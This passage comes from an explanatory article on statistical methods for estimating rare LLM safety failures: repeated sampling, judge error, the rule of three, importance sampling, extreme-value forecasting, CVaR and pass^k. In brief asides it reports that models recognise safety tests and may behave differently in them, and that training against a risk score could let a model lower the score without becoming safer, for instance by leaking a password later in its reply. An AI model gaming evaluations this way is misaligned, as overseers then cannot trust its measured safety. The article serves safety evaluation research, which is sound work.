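Broadwater and Broadwater also tried to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later. They trained a program on the five-response results and the text of the prompts, then used it to rank the prompts that had passed. For Qwen, the top tenth of the ranking contained 201 of the 790 hidden failures, about 2.5 times as many as a random tenth would contain. A much simpler rule, which picked the prompts most similar in meaning to ones that had already failed, found 190. For Gemma, the program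 did less well, finding 40 of 214 hidden failures. A tester with little money could use such a ranking to decide where to sample further, but not to declare the lower-ranked prompts safe, since most of the hidden failures were among them.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues took far more samples per request. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, another safety benchmark, without any jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's refusals). Each model answered every request once at temperature 0 and 10,000 times at temperature 1.

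| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with any harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In the single-answer test, all five models handled the median request safely. After 10,000 answers to each request, three of them had produced something harmful on more than half of the requests. A request counts toward that share even if the model refused it 9,999 times, so the result does not mean that these models usually comply.

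The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after 1,000 samples it gave them to more. The other three models ranked in the same order in both cases. A model that fails fairly often on a few requests can look worse than one that fails very rarely on many, until the tester draws enough samples to find the rare failures.

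Angell and colleagues changed the temperature as well as the number of answers, so either could have caused the increase. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) varied them separately on 100 unmodified harmful requests. At temperature 1, the judge flagged Llama-3.1-8B on 12% of requests with one answer, 31% with ten, 56% with 100 and 71% with 1,000. With one answer at temperature 0, it flagged the model on 16% of requests. The increase therefore came from the extra answers.

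Other researchers recommend much smaller samples. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that judging each prompt by a single answer misclassified 7.6% of them, and advised testers to collect at least three. Broadwater's estimates of the average failure rate stabilized after 20 to 50 responses per prompt. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports that extra samples kept revealing harmful behaviour, but with diminishing returns beyond a moderate number.

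These recommendations suit different purposes. Three answers are often enough to tell whether a model usually refuses a prompt, and 50 give a fair estimate of a failure rate of several percent. But a failure that happens 1% of the time has only a 3% chance of appearing in three answers, and one that happens 0.01% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of appearing in 50.

### False alarms add up too

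The formula for finding a failure also applies to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, and a model gives 10,000 harmless responses to a prompt, the judge has a 63% chance of flagging at least one. A tester who counts any flag as a failure would report that 63% of safe prompts had failed. To keep that figure below 5%, the judge must wrongly flag fewer than about one in 195,000 harmless responses. Checking a few hundred responses by hand cannot establish an error rate that low.

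Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can matter. They sent Llama 2 7B, an older model, 50 harmful requests 100 times each. A single answer per request had produced no failures according to any of their three automated judges. With 100 answers, the judges disagreed widely about how many requests had produced at least one harmful answer:

| Judge | Requests with any harmful answer in 100 |
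|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written scoring instructions | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | about 42% |

The first method counts an answer as harmful if it contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals, so it also counts incoherent text. Repeated sampling revealed more failures by every measure, but the size of the increase depended on the judge.

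Angell and colleagues used a model trained for the StrongREJECT benchmark as their judge. They acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, but do not report checking theirs against human opinion. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that the same judge had flagged, and only 1,437 (22%) were labelled harmful. Beyer and colleagues had two people review 400 responses flagged by this judge. The reviewers upheld 59% of the flags on single answers and 54% of the flags where the judge had flagged only one answer out of many.

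Most of these responses came from attacks that try to make a model misbehave, often by searching through many candidates, so the two percentages may not apply to the plain requests in Angell and colleagues' study. They can still serve as a stress test. If every request counted against Llama-3.1-8B had only one flagged answer, and only 22% of the flags were correct, about 16% of all requests would still have produced a truly harmful answer, ten times the share in the single-answer test.

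Comparing models provides another check. After 10,000 answers to each request, the judge had flagged at least one answer from Olmo-3-7B on only 17.9% of requests. If it had wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, that figure would have been at least 63%. Its false-alarm rate on Olmo's answers must therefore have been below about one in 50,000. At that rate, false alarms could explain no more than 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. This assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both models. Schwinn and colleagues found that the accuracy of the judges they tested varied with the model and the type of attack, so a large error is less likely but still possible.

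The same reasoning applies to Broadwater and Broadwater's results. In their check of 200 responses, the judge flagged 90, and the human reviewer agreed with 73 of those flags. The judge missed 23 of the 96 responses that the reviewer considered failures. A false-alarm rate of one in 860 would be enough to produce the 790 hidden failures they found for Qwen, and their check was too small to exclude that rate. However, that rate would have produced far more than the 214 hidden failures they found for Gemma. If false alarms explained all of Gemma's hidden failures, the same rate would explain only about 190 of Qwen's.

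Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses to a request instead of stopping at the first. If 54% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, three flags give a 90% chance that at least one response is harmful. But judges, like other models, can repeat their mistakes. On some requests, the four judges in the study agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong, so a human still needs to read some of the flagged responses.

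### What counts as a failure

Even a perfect judge needs a definition of failure. Broadwater compared Gemma 3n E4B with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 90 AIRBench prompts with 100 responses to each. Broadwater then calculated how many failures to expect in 100,000 uses.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
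| Also inadequate refusals | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

GPT-OSS-20B was safer by all three definitions, by a factor of 2.5 to 11 depending on the definition. Gemma often failed to refuse clearly, while about 6% of GPT-OSS-20B's responses were gibberish. The gibberish matters to a company that wants a dependable assistant, though someone worried about misuse can ignore it.

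By the second definition, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time in this study. Broadwater and Broadwater used the same definition and a version of the same model, and measured 0.63% on the full benchmark. The two studies used different prompts and slightly different temperatures, but neither difference obviously explains a thirtyfold gap. Instructions placed before the user's message can have an effect of that order. When Broadwater and Broadwater gave Qwen the StrongREJECT requests, 6.2% of its responses were unsafe without a safety instruction and 0.6% with one. A failure rate therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up, and a user with different instructions could see a very different rate.

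### Does temperature 0 remove the problem?

A developer might hope to avoid rare failures from random draws by always choosing the most likely token (temperature 0). Larsen recommends this setting for safety-critical uses because it gave the most stable behaviour. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that testing without randomness is misleading, because it hides rare dangerous answers and makes it easy to reproduce any failure that an attacker finds.

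If a system is perfectly deterministic, each prompt either always fails or never does, so a person who repeats a refused request gains nothing. But people word their requests differently, and some will use a wording that always fails, so determinism need not lower the average failure rate across users. In Broadwater's tests, the failure rate hardly changed between temperature 0 and 0.8 for three of the four models, including GPT-4o. For GPT-OSS-20B, it was about 8% at temperature 0, compared with 3% at 0.8.

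### Test prompts and real use

AIRBench and StrongREJECT consist of requests that a model should refuse or handle with care, and most requests from users are nothing like these. Multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by a product's total traffic would therefore greatly exaggerate the number of failures. If one real message in 10,000 resembled an AIRBench prompt, Qwen's failure rate of 7.5% would produce about 7.5 such failures per million messages, whereas applying that rate to every message would give 75,000. Angell and colleagues chose requests likely to cause failures because they needed enough failures to test their method, and they suggest simulating ordinary users in future work.

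Sending exactly the same prompt 10,000 times is also unusual. It most resembles the behaviour of someone who wants a harmful answer and keeps asking until they get one. Different users with similar questions will word them differently. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to trick the target model, the estimated chance of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude.

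For accidental failures in ordinary use, the average rate over real conversations is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to estimate this rate before release. The company takes past conversations, has the new model regenerate the last reply, and uses a judge to look for problems. In one experiment, OpenAI tested five of its models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, on about 100,000 public conversations and compared the results with estimates from actual use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) reports that even public conversations gave useful information about failure rates in the company's products.

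These models are much stronger than the ones in the repeated-sampling studies. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that when a type of failure became much more or less common from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. It also reports that a model asked whether it was being tested recognised standard safety tests at least 98.9% of the time. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and drawing more samples from the same test would not correct for that. Williams and colleagues found that models classified the simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones.

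The simulation generates only one new reply per conversation. Its result, like the 7.5% for Qwen, is an average that can be used to predict the total number of failures, but not to identify which of the conversations that went well would have gone badly on another try. The news site AlgeriaTech reports that the estimates are typically off by a factor of 1.5 and occasionally by a factor of ten, and that the method cannot reliably detect behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times a day.

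## How can rare failures be measured with limited samples?

The simplest way to measure the rate of a rare failure is to sample the model many times and count the failures. If there are none, the true rate may still be above zero, but the result limits how high it can plausibly be.

### The rule of three

As before, the chance that *n* independent responses contain no failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the failure rate. A tester who sees a clean record can rule out any *p* that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

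(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a test of *n* responses produces no failures, 3/*n* is an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. This is called the rule of three. Showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 responses takes about 30,000 responses with no failures. For very small samples, the exact formula is better. Missile testers usually had at most fifteen flights, and by the exact formula, fifteen successful flights rule out only wild-shot rates above 18%.

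A model has to be much safer than the bound to be likely to pass. If it fails on average once in 30,000 responses, a test of 30,000 responses has a 63% chance of catching at least one failure. For a 90% chance of no failures, the true rate must be below about one in 285,000. A test with one failure can still be useful. The failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so 47,000 responses with one failure give the same bound as 30,000 with none, provided that the tester fixed the number of responses in advance.

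Measuring a failure rate *p* takes more responses than bounding it. The random error in a count of rare failures is roughly the square root of the count, so a standard error of 10% of the count requires about 100 failures, or about 100/*p* responses.

| Failure rate | Clean responses needed to rule out a higher rate | Responses needed to measure it with a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 |
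| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

The rule also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it misses a quarter of them, the bound is 4/*n*.

### When samples are not independent

A tester could collect 30,000 responses by sending 300 prompts 100 times each. Suppose that some prompts fail 28% of the time, the average for Qwen 2.5 7B's vulnerable prompts in the previous section, and that the rest never fail. A vulnerable prompt would almost certainly fail at least once in 100 tries, so seeing no failures would mean that none of the 300 prompts is vulnerable. By the rule of three, up to 1% of all prompts could still be vulnerable, which allows an average failure rate of up to 0.28%. That is 28 times the 0.01% bound for 30,000 independent responses. Sending 30,000 different prompts once each would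 restore the 0.01% bound but reveal little about any one prompt.

Shared server conditions can also link responses, and Broadwater warns that error estimates based on independence may then be too optimistic.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of responses needed to estimate a rare failure rate. The tester samples responses from a substitute model that fails more often, then weights each failure to correct for the difference. Angell and colleagues used a modified copy of the model under test that was more willing to give harmful answers.

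Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the model under test writes response *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that the substitute does. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the response is a failure and 0 otherwise. For *n* responses drawn from the substitute, the estimated failure probability is

*p̂* = (1/*n*) × Σ *h*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) *P*(*x<sub>i</sub>*)/*Q*(*x<sub>i</sub>*)

The weight *P*/*Q* is called the likelihood ratio. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The tester needs these probabilities for both models. Building the kind of substitute that Angell and colleagues used also requires access to the model's internal parameters.

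For example, suppose a model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the model under test | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Probability in the substitute | 1 in 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Weight | 0.0005 | 10 |
| Expected number in 1,000 responses from the substitute | 200 | 0.01 |

The method works very well for failure A. About 200 of the 1,000 responses fail, and 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000 gives the correct probability of 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 6% of that value. Direct sampling would need 2.5 million responses to be as precise.

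But the substitute produces failure B so rarely that B doesn't appear in 99% of tests, and the estimate in those tests is about 1 in 10,000, half the true total. In the other 1%, a single B adds 10/1,000 to the estimate and makes it about 50 times too high. These errors cancel over many repetitions, so the method is statistically unbiased even though nearly every result is too low. If the substitute could never produce B, the average would also be too low.

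The tester gets no warning, because the 200 observed failures all have the same weight and the estimate looks precise. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage and point out that testers cannot tell from the observed weights whether the substitute undersamples other routes to failure. Long responses are especially difficult because the weight is a product over all the tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 2% in the same direction at each of 200 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of 52.

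### How much importance sampling saves

Angell and colleagues compared their estimates for five small open models with 10,000 direct samples per request. Importance sampling gave matching estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. About 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 direct samples would have only a 5% chance of including a failure.

They also measured how often two of the models flattered the user or invented facts in reply to harmless but leading questions. The method saved the most samples where the behaviour was rare and few where it was common. Making the substitute model more prone to the behaviour did not always help, because its responses became less like the original model's and their weights became more uneven.

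The comparison could only check failures that direct sampling had found, because Angell and colleagues left out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. It therefore provides little evidence of accuracy for failure rates below 1 in 10,000. For one request, they estimated that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully five times in a trillion attempts. Nobody could confirm this estimate by direct sampling, and a substitute that missed the main type of failure could produce an equally low one.

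Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, retested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 responses per run. Averaged over five runs, its estimates for three categories of harmful request were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. These failures were not very rare, with rates of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25% according to direct sampling. With the same budget, direct sampling would typically have been off by only about 9%, 7% and 28%. In the first two categories the substitute failed no more often than the original model, which suggests poor tuning. The method can therefore perform badly, but the retest did not measure its performance on the rare failures for which it was designed.

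Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that uses the original model instead of a substitute. The model writes many responses in parallel, and the program pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to lead to a failure. It copies responses in groups that have few members but seem likely to lead to a failure, drops some from crowded groups, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. For example, if it replaces a response that has a weight of 1/1,000 with ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 1/10,000.

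The errors on the three categories were 14%, 16% and 26%, which are lower than the retested method's but not clearly lower than direct sampling's. For a failure with a probability of about 1 in 80,000 in a small story-writing model, the best version needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. The grouping has to be informative, since random groups gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs.

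The new method has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues collected samples for one definition of a toxic story and reused them for a broader one that covered 6.6 times as many stories. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 3% off for the original definition but 58% too low for the broader one. Its substitute rarely produced the milder stories that now counted, like failure B in the example. Most versions of the new method were within about 2%.

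Yang and colleagues report much larger reductions in computation for much rarer events. They trained a substitute to make a chosen word appear in a short text. This failure is artificial, but its true probability can be calculated accurately even when it is as low as one in a billion. For GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, their method needed less than 1/800 of the computation of direct sampling, including training. After training, about 95% of estimates based on 128 responses were within a factor of 15 of the true probability.

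Training made the method wasteful for more common events. When the event was three words appearing in order, with a probability of 1 in 400, the method used about 60 times as much compute as direct sampling. The two used the same amount when the probability was about 1 in 30,000. The method also needs a signal that guides training towards the failure, which is simple to provide when the failure is a given word but harder when it is an agent deleting important data.

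### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Importance sampling deliberately produces many failures, which could be dangerous if they are severe. Angell and colleagues use it to estimate the risk of one query at a time, but a deployed model may receive billions of different queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one.

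They first estimate the failure probability *p* of each test query, then convert it to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

which rises with *p*. Next they take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of *S*(ψ), the share of queries that score at least that high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that for many distributions these points will lie close to a straight line:

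ln *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

Extending the line gives a predicted score for the riskiest query in a larger set, and reversing the conversion turns that score back into a probability.

On this scale, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent of *p* by a constant. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the line puts one query in 100 at a failure probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> or more, and one in 1,000 at 10<sup>−4</sup> or more. The exponent falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase divides it by 1.5.

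| Share of queries at or above this risk | Failure probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.22% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

The tester would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to fail about once in 60 attempts, even though no query in the test failed more often than about once in 10,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on queries that asked for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They usually defined a failure as the model writing one specific harmful sentence, because computing the probability of a given sentence takes only one calculation.

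The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average, which made the worst of them nearly useless. The typical forecast was therefore much better than the average error suggests.

In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The average logarithmic error was 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. The error was small partly because the highest probabilities were probably already large, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

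### Why the middle of the data predicts the tail poorly

For comparison, Jones and colleagues also fitted a log-normal model, which assumes that the scores of all the queries are normally distributed. It calculates the expected maximum from the mean and standard deviation of the whole sample. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250, compared with 1.7 for the line through the top ten. It underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, while the line did so 34% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

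The log-normal fit does worse because nearly all of its data come from ordinary queries. Many distributions are similar in the middle but differ greatly in the tail. For example, a normal distribution and a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve from extreme value theory, can have the same mean and standard deviation. The highest 1 in 20 values then start 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in the normal distribution and 1.9 in the Gumbel. The highest 1 in 100,000 start at 4.3 and 8.5 standard deviations, respectively. A sample of 100 values could easily fail to distinguish the two distributions, but they would give very different forecasts for the worst of 100,000.

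More data does not correct a wrong assumption about the shape of a distribution. Jones and colleagues forecast how many queries would exceed a given failure probability. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the line's average logarithmic error from 0.84 to 0.76 but raised the log-normal model's from 3.31 to 4.04. The extra queries made the log-normal model's estimate of the middle more precise without correcting the tail, just as a more precise CEP gives no better information about wild shots.

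The line through the top ten depends on only ten values, so one unusual query can tilt it. Extrapolating from it also works only if the tail stays straight beyond the largest value in the test.

### Later tests of the forecasts

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user messages marked as toxic. They defined risk as the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 messages underestimated the highest risk among 2,050 messages by a factor of about 60.

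Schwarzer and Niekum trace the forecast's error to three causes. Random variation among the ten highest scores usually makes the forecast too high, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk only 34% of the time. A curved tail can cause an error in either direction. A rare, risky kind of query that is missing from the test makes the forecast too low.

Suppose one query in 100 million belongs to such a kind. A test of a million queries has a 99% chance of containing none, while a deployment with 10 billion queries would contain about 100. If the common queries provide no information about the rare kind, no line fitted to them can predict its risk.

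Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model itself until forecasts from small test sets match the results on large ones. They tried this on a model instructed to keep a password secret, where a few attacks were especially effective but usually missing from the test set. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. On the toxic messages, a gentler form of training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of messages.

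This remedy requires a set of training queries as large as the deployment it simulates, so it makes most sense for a developer who will need many later forecasts from small tests. The largest model trained this way had 8 billion parameters. Training against a risk score can also teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model and found no leaks after training, compared with 388 before.

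### When the test does not match real use

Direct sampling, importance sampling and extreme value forecasting all estimate failure rates for the queries and settings used in the test. Applying these estimates to real use assumes that its queries and settings match those in the test, and the rates of rare failures are especially sensitive to small differences.

Suppose a model gives a clean response to each of 30,000 different queries, so the bound on its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If the test left out a kind of query that makes up 1% of real use, the model might fail on all of those queries. The bound for real use is then about 1%, a hundred times higher. To support a bound near 1 in 10,000 without further assumptions, the test must represent all but about one in 10,000 real queries.

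The wording of a query can matter as much as its subject. Angell and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer each of 100 harmful requests 100 times. It gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording, and to 61% when they used the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be far too low for the wordings users type.

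Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They suggest drawing the test queries from past use or a small public trial, but note that attackers adapt to a model and that people find new uses for it. Angell and colleagues report accurate predictions for unseen queries, but under favourable conditions. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests between a test set and a deployment set, so almost every request had versions in both.

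Schwarzer and Niekum also tried a less favourable division, in which the test set for the password experiment contained only the mildest kind of attack, and the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that even when two sets of queries are very similar by standard statistical measures, their worst cases can differ by any amount if the deployment is large enough.

A tester can avoid this problem by defining an artificial set of queries and limiting any claims to that set. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts with a fixed mathematical procedure and measure how often the prompts lead to extremely long or repetitive replies. They search in stages. If each stage keeps the worst tenth of the prompts and generates more like them, four stages reach the worst 1 in 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events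 in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) multiplies probabilities from successive stages in a similar way to estimate risks between 10<sup>−5</sup> and 10<sup>−9</sup>.

Eshra and colleagues' method needs only a model's replies, so they could apply it to commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in some cases with as few as 200 prompts. Their estimates changed considerably when they generated the prompts with a different procedure, so they present their probabilities as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as failure rates in real use.

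Even real conversations may not represent all use. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 for OpenAI's simulated deployments. For most of their experiments, they used only conversations without attached files, from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data. If a model tends to fail when it reads long attached documents, the remaining conversations would not reveal it, however many there were.

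## What should be reported beside the median?

A tester runs two AI systems 1,000 times each and gives every outcome a loss, a number for the harm it caused. System A has a loss of 0 in 970 runs and 10 in the other 30. System B also has a loss of 0 in 970 runs, but it has a loss of 10 in 25 runs and 1,000 in the remaining five. A loss of 10 might stand for a report that someone has to correct, and a loss of 1,000 for a deleted database.

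| Summary | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | 0 | 0 |
| Failure rate | 3% | 3% |
| 99% quantile | 10 | 10 |
| Mean loss | 0.3 | 5.25 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 10 | 505 |
| Largest loss | 10 | 1,000 |

The median, the failure rate and the 99% quantile are the same for both systems. The 99% quantile does not show the difference because only 0.5% of B's outcomes are extreme. The 99.9% quantile would be 10 for A and 1,000 for B, but a tester would have little reason to choose it unless they already suspected failures that rare.

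### Severity beyond the quantile

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss across the worst outcomes, up to a stated share such as 1%. For 1,000 outcomes, the worst 1% are the ten with the largest losses. Each of those losses is 10 for system A, so its CVaR is 10. For system B, five are 1,000 and five are 10, so its CVaR is 505.

A quantile marks only where the worst 1% begins, whereas CVaR depends on every loss beyond that point. If B's five extreme losses were 10,000 each instead of 1,000, the 99% quantile would still be 10, but the CVaR would rise to 5,005. In symbols, if *q*(*u*) is the quantile at level *u*, the CVaR beyond level α is

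CVaR = (1/(1 − α)) × ∫<sub>α</sub><sup>1</sup> *q*(*u*) d*u*

For system B and α = 0.99, *q*(*u*) is 10 over the first half of the range and 1,000 over the second half.

Some authors define CVaR as the average of all losses at or above the quantile, which gives a different answer when many losses are tied at the quantile. Thirty of B's losses are at least 10, and they average 175, so this definition gives 175 instead of 505. Ties are common in AI tests because judges often use only a few grades of severity, so a report should state which definition it uses.

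The mean loss also separates the two systems, and it is the better guide for someone who will bear all the losses and can afford the largest. Over 10,000 uses, that person should expect to lose about 3,000 with system A and 52,500 with system B. But a third system, with 525 losses of 10 and 475 of 0, would have the same mean as B and never lose more than 10 at once. A company that would go bankrupt from a single loss of 1,000 should prefer it to B, even though it fails more than half the time.

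Estimating CVaR accurately can take many runs. Suppose each run of system B has a 0.5% chance of a loss of 1,000. About 60% of 100-run tests will include no such loss, and in those tests B will look like A. The worst 1% of 100 runs is a single run, so the estimated CVaR will be either 1,000 or at most 10, while the true value is 505. Getting the standard error down to about 10% would take about 20,000 runs. The mean has the same problem, because 100 runs of B typically average about 0.25 without an extreme loss and over 10 with one.

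The result also depends on how the tester scores severity. If a deleted database counted as a loss of 100 instead of 1,000, B's CVaR would be 55.

### Does CVaR change the ranking of real models?

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used CVaR to compare 11 language models on 901 prompts about socially sensitive subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 judged each answer for bias, unfair treatment, ethical problems and unreliable claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also among the 11 models, so each of them judged its own answers as well. The researchers turned the judgements into four harm scores between 0 and 1, then combined them into one loss:

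*L* = −Σ ln(1 − *h<sub>i</sub>*)

The logarithm gives extra weight to severe harm. Four scores of 0.1 produce a loss of 0.42, while one score of 0.9 and three zeros produce a loss of 2.3. The main result for each model was its average loss on the worst 5% of prompts (about 45).

| Model | Mean loss | CVaR, worst 5% | Rank by mean | Rank by CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 1 | 1 |
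| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 | 6 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 11 | 11 |

Ranking the models by CVaR instead of the mean swapped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leaving the other nine models in place. That swap may be due to chance, because the two means are only 0.014 apart. The choice of judges affected the ranking more. Leaving out either the Claude judge or the Gemini judge reversed the order of three pairs of models.

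No two models in the paper's results fit the abstract's claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro differ twofold in CVaR, but their means differ almost threefold. The paper also says CVaR would reverse a decision between gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat, but they rank seventh and eighth by both measures.

The rankings agree partly because the mean already reflects the tail when most losses are close to zero. The worst 5% of prompts account for more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's mean loss. For these models and prompts, a tester who wanted only a ranking could have used the mean.

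CVaR may be more useful for setting a limit. Abhishek and colleagues suggest that a buyer choose a maximum acceptable CVaR and reject every model above it, whatever its mean. Their scores allow only comparisons between models, because the scores don't measure the probability or cost of real harm. The researchers also collected only one answer per prompt, so their tail consists of the worst prompts. If a prompt produced a terrible answer once in 100 tries, their test would usually have recorded a harmless one.

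### Worst-of-k and pass^k

Worst-of-*k* is the worst result in *k* attempts at the same task. It is easy to explain but depends heavily on *k*. The chance that system B's worst result is a loss of 1,000 is 2.5% in five attempts, 39% in 100 and 95% in 600, so two testers who use different values of *k* can't compare their results. Worst-of-*k* is most useful when the number of attempts in real use is known, for example when a service blocks an attacker after 100 tries.

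Pass^*k* is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts. If the agent succeeds on task *t* with probability *p<sub>t</sub>* and the attempts are independent, pass^*k* is the average of *p<sub>t</sub><sup>k</sup>* over all tasks. The similarly named pass@*k* is the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Together they distinguish the two test suites with 10% error that an average treats as equal:

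| | Every task fails 10% of the time | One task in ten always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| pass@8 | almost 100% | 90% |

As *k* grows, pass^*k* falls towards the share of tasks that the agent never fails.

A tester with more than *k* attempts per task should use all of them. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten attempts at a task, nine of the 45 ways to choose eight attempts leave out the failure, so the task contributes 9/45, or 20%, to pass^8. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power would give 43%, but that method overestimates on average because it treats lucky results as the true rate.

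Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports pass^5, the share of tasks on which a model succeeds in all five attempts, for 18 models on routine business tasks. Toloka is an AI data company, so it has a commercial interest in such tests. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 52%, and the most generous way of scoring raised this only to about 60%. If it had a 60% chance of success on every task, it would have passed all five attempts on only about 8% of tasks. Most of its failures were therefore probably on tasks that it fails repeatedly. More attempts will rarely help with those, so a user needs a better agent or clearer instructions.

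Pass^*k* doesn't measure how severe failures are. Systems A and B both succeed 97% of the time, so if each repeated a single task, both would have a pass^8 of 78%.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, propose twelve metrics for agents, in four groups.

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same result, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
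| Robustness | How much accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change and when someone rewords the instructions |
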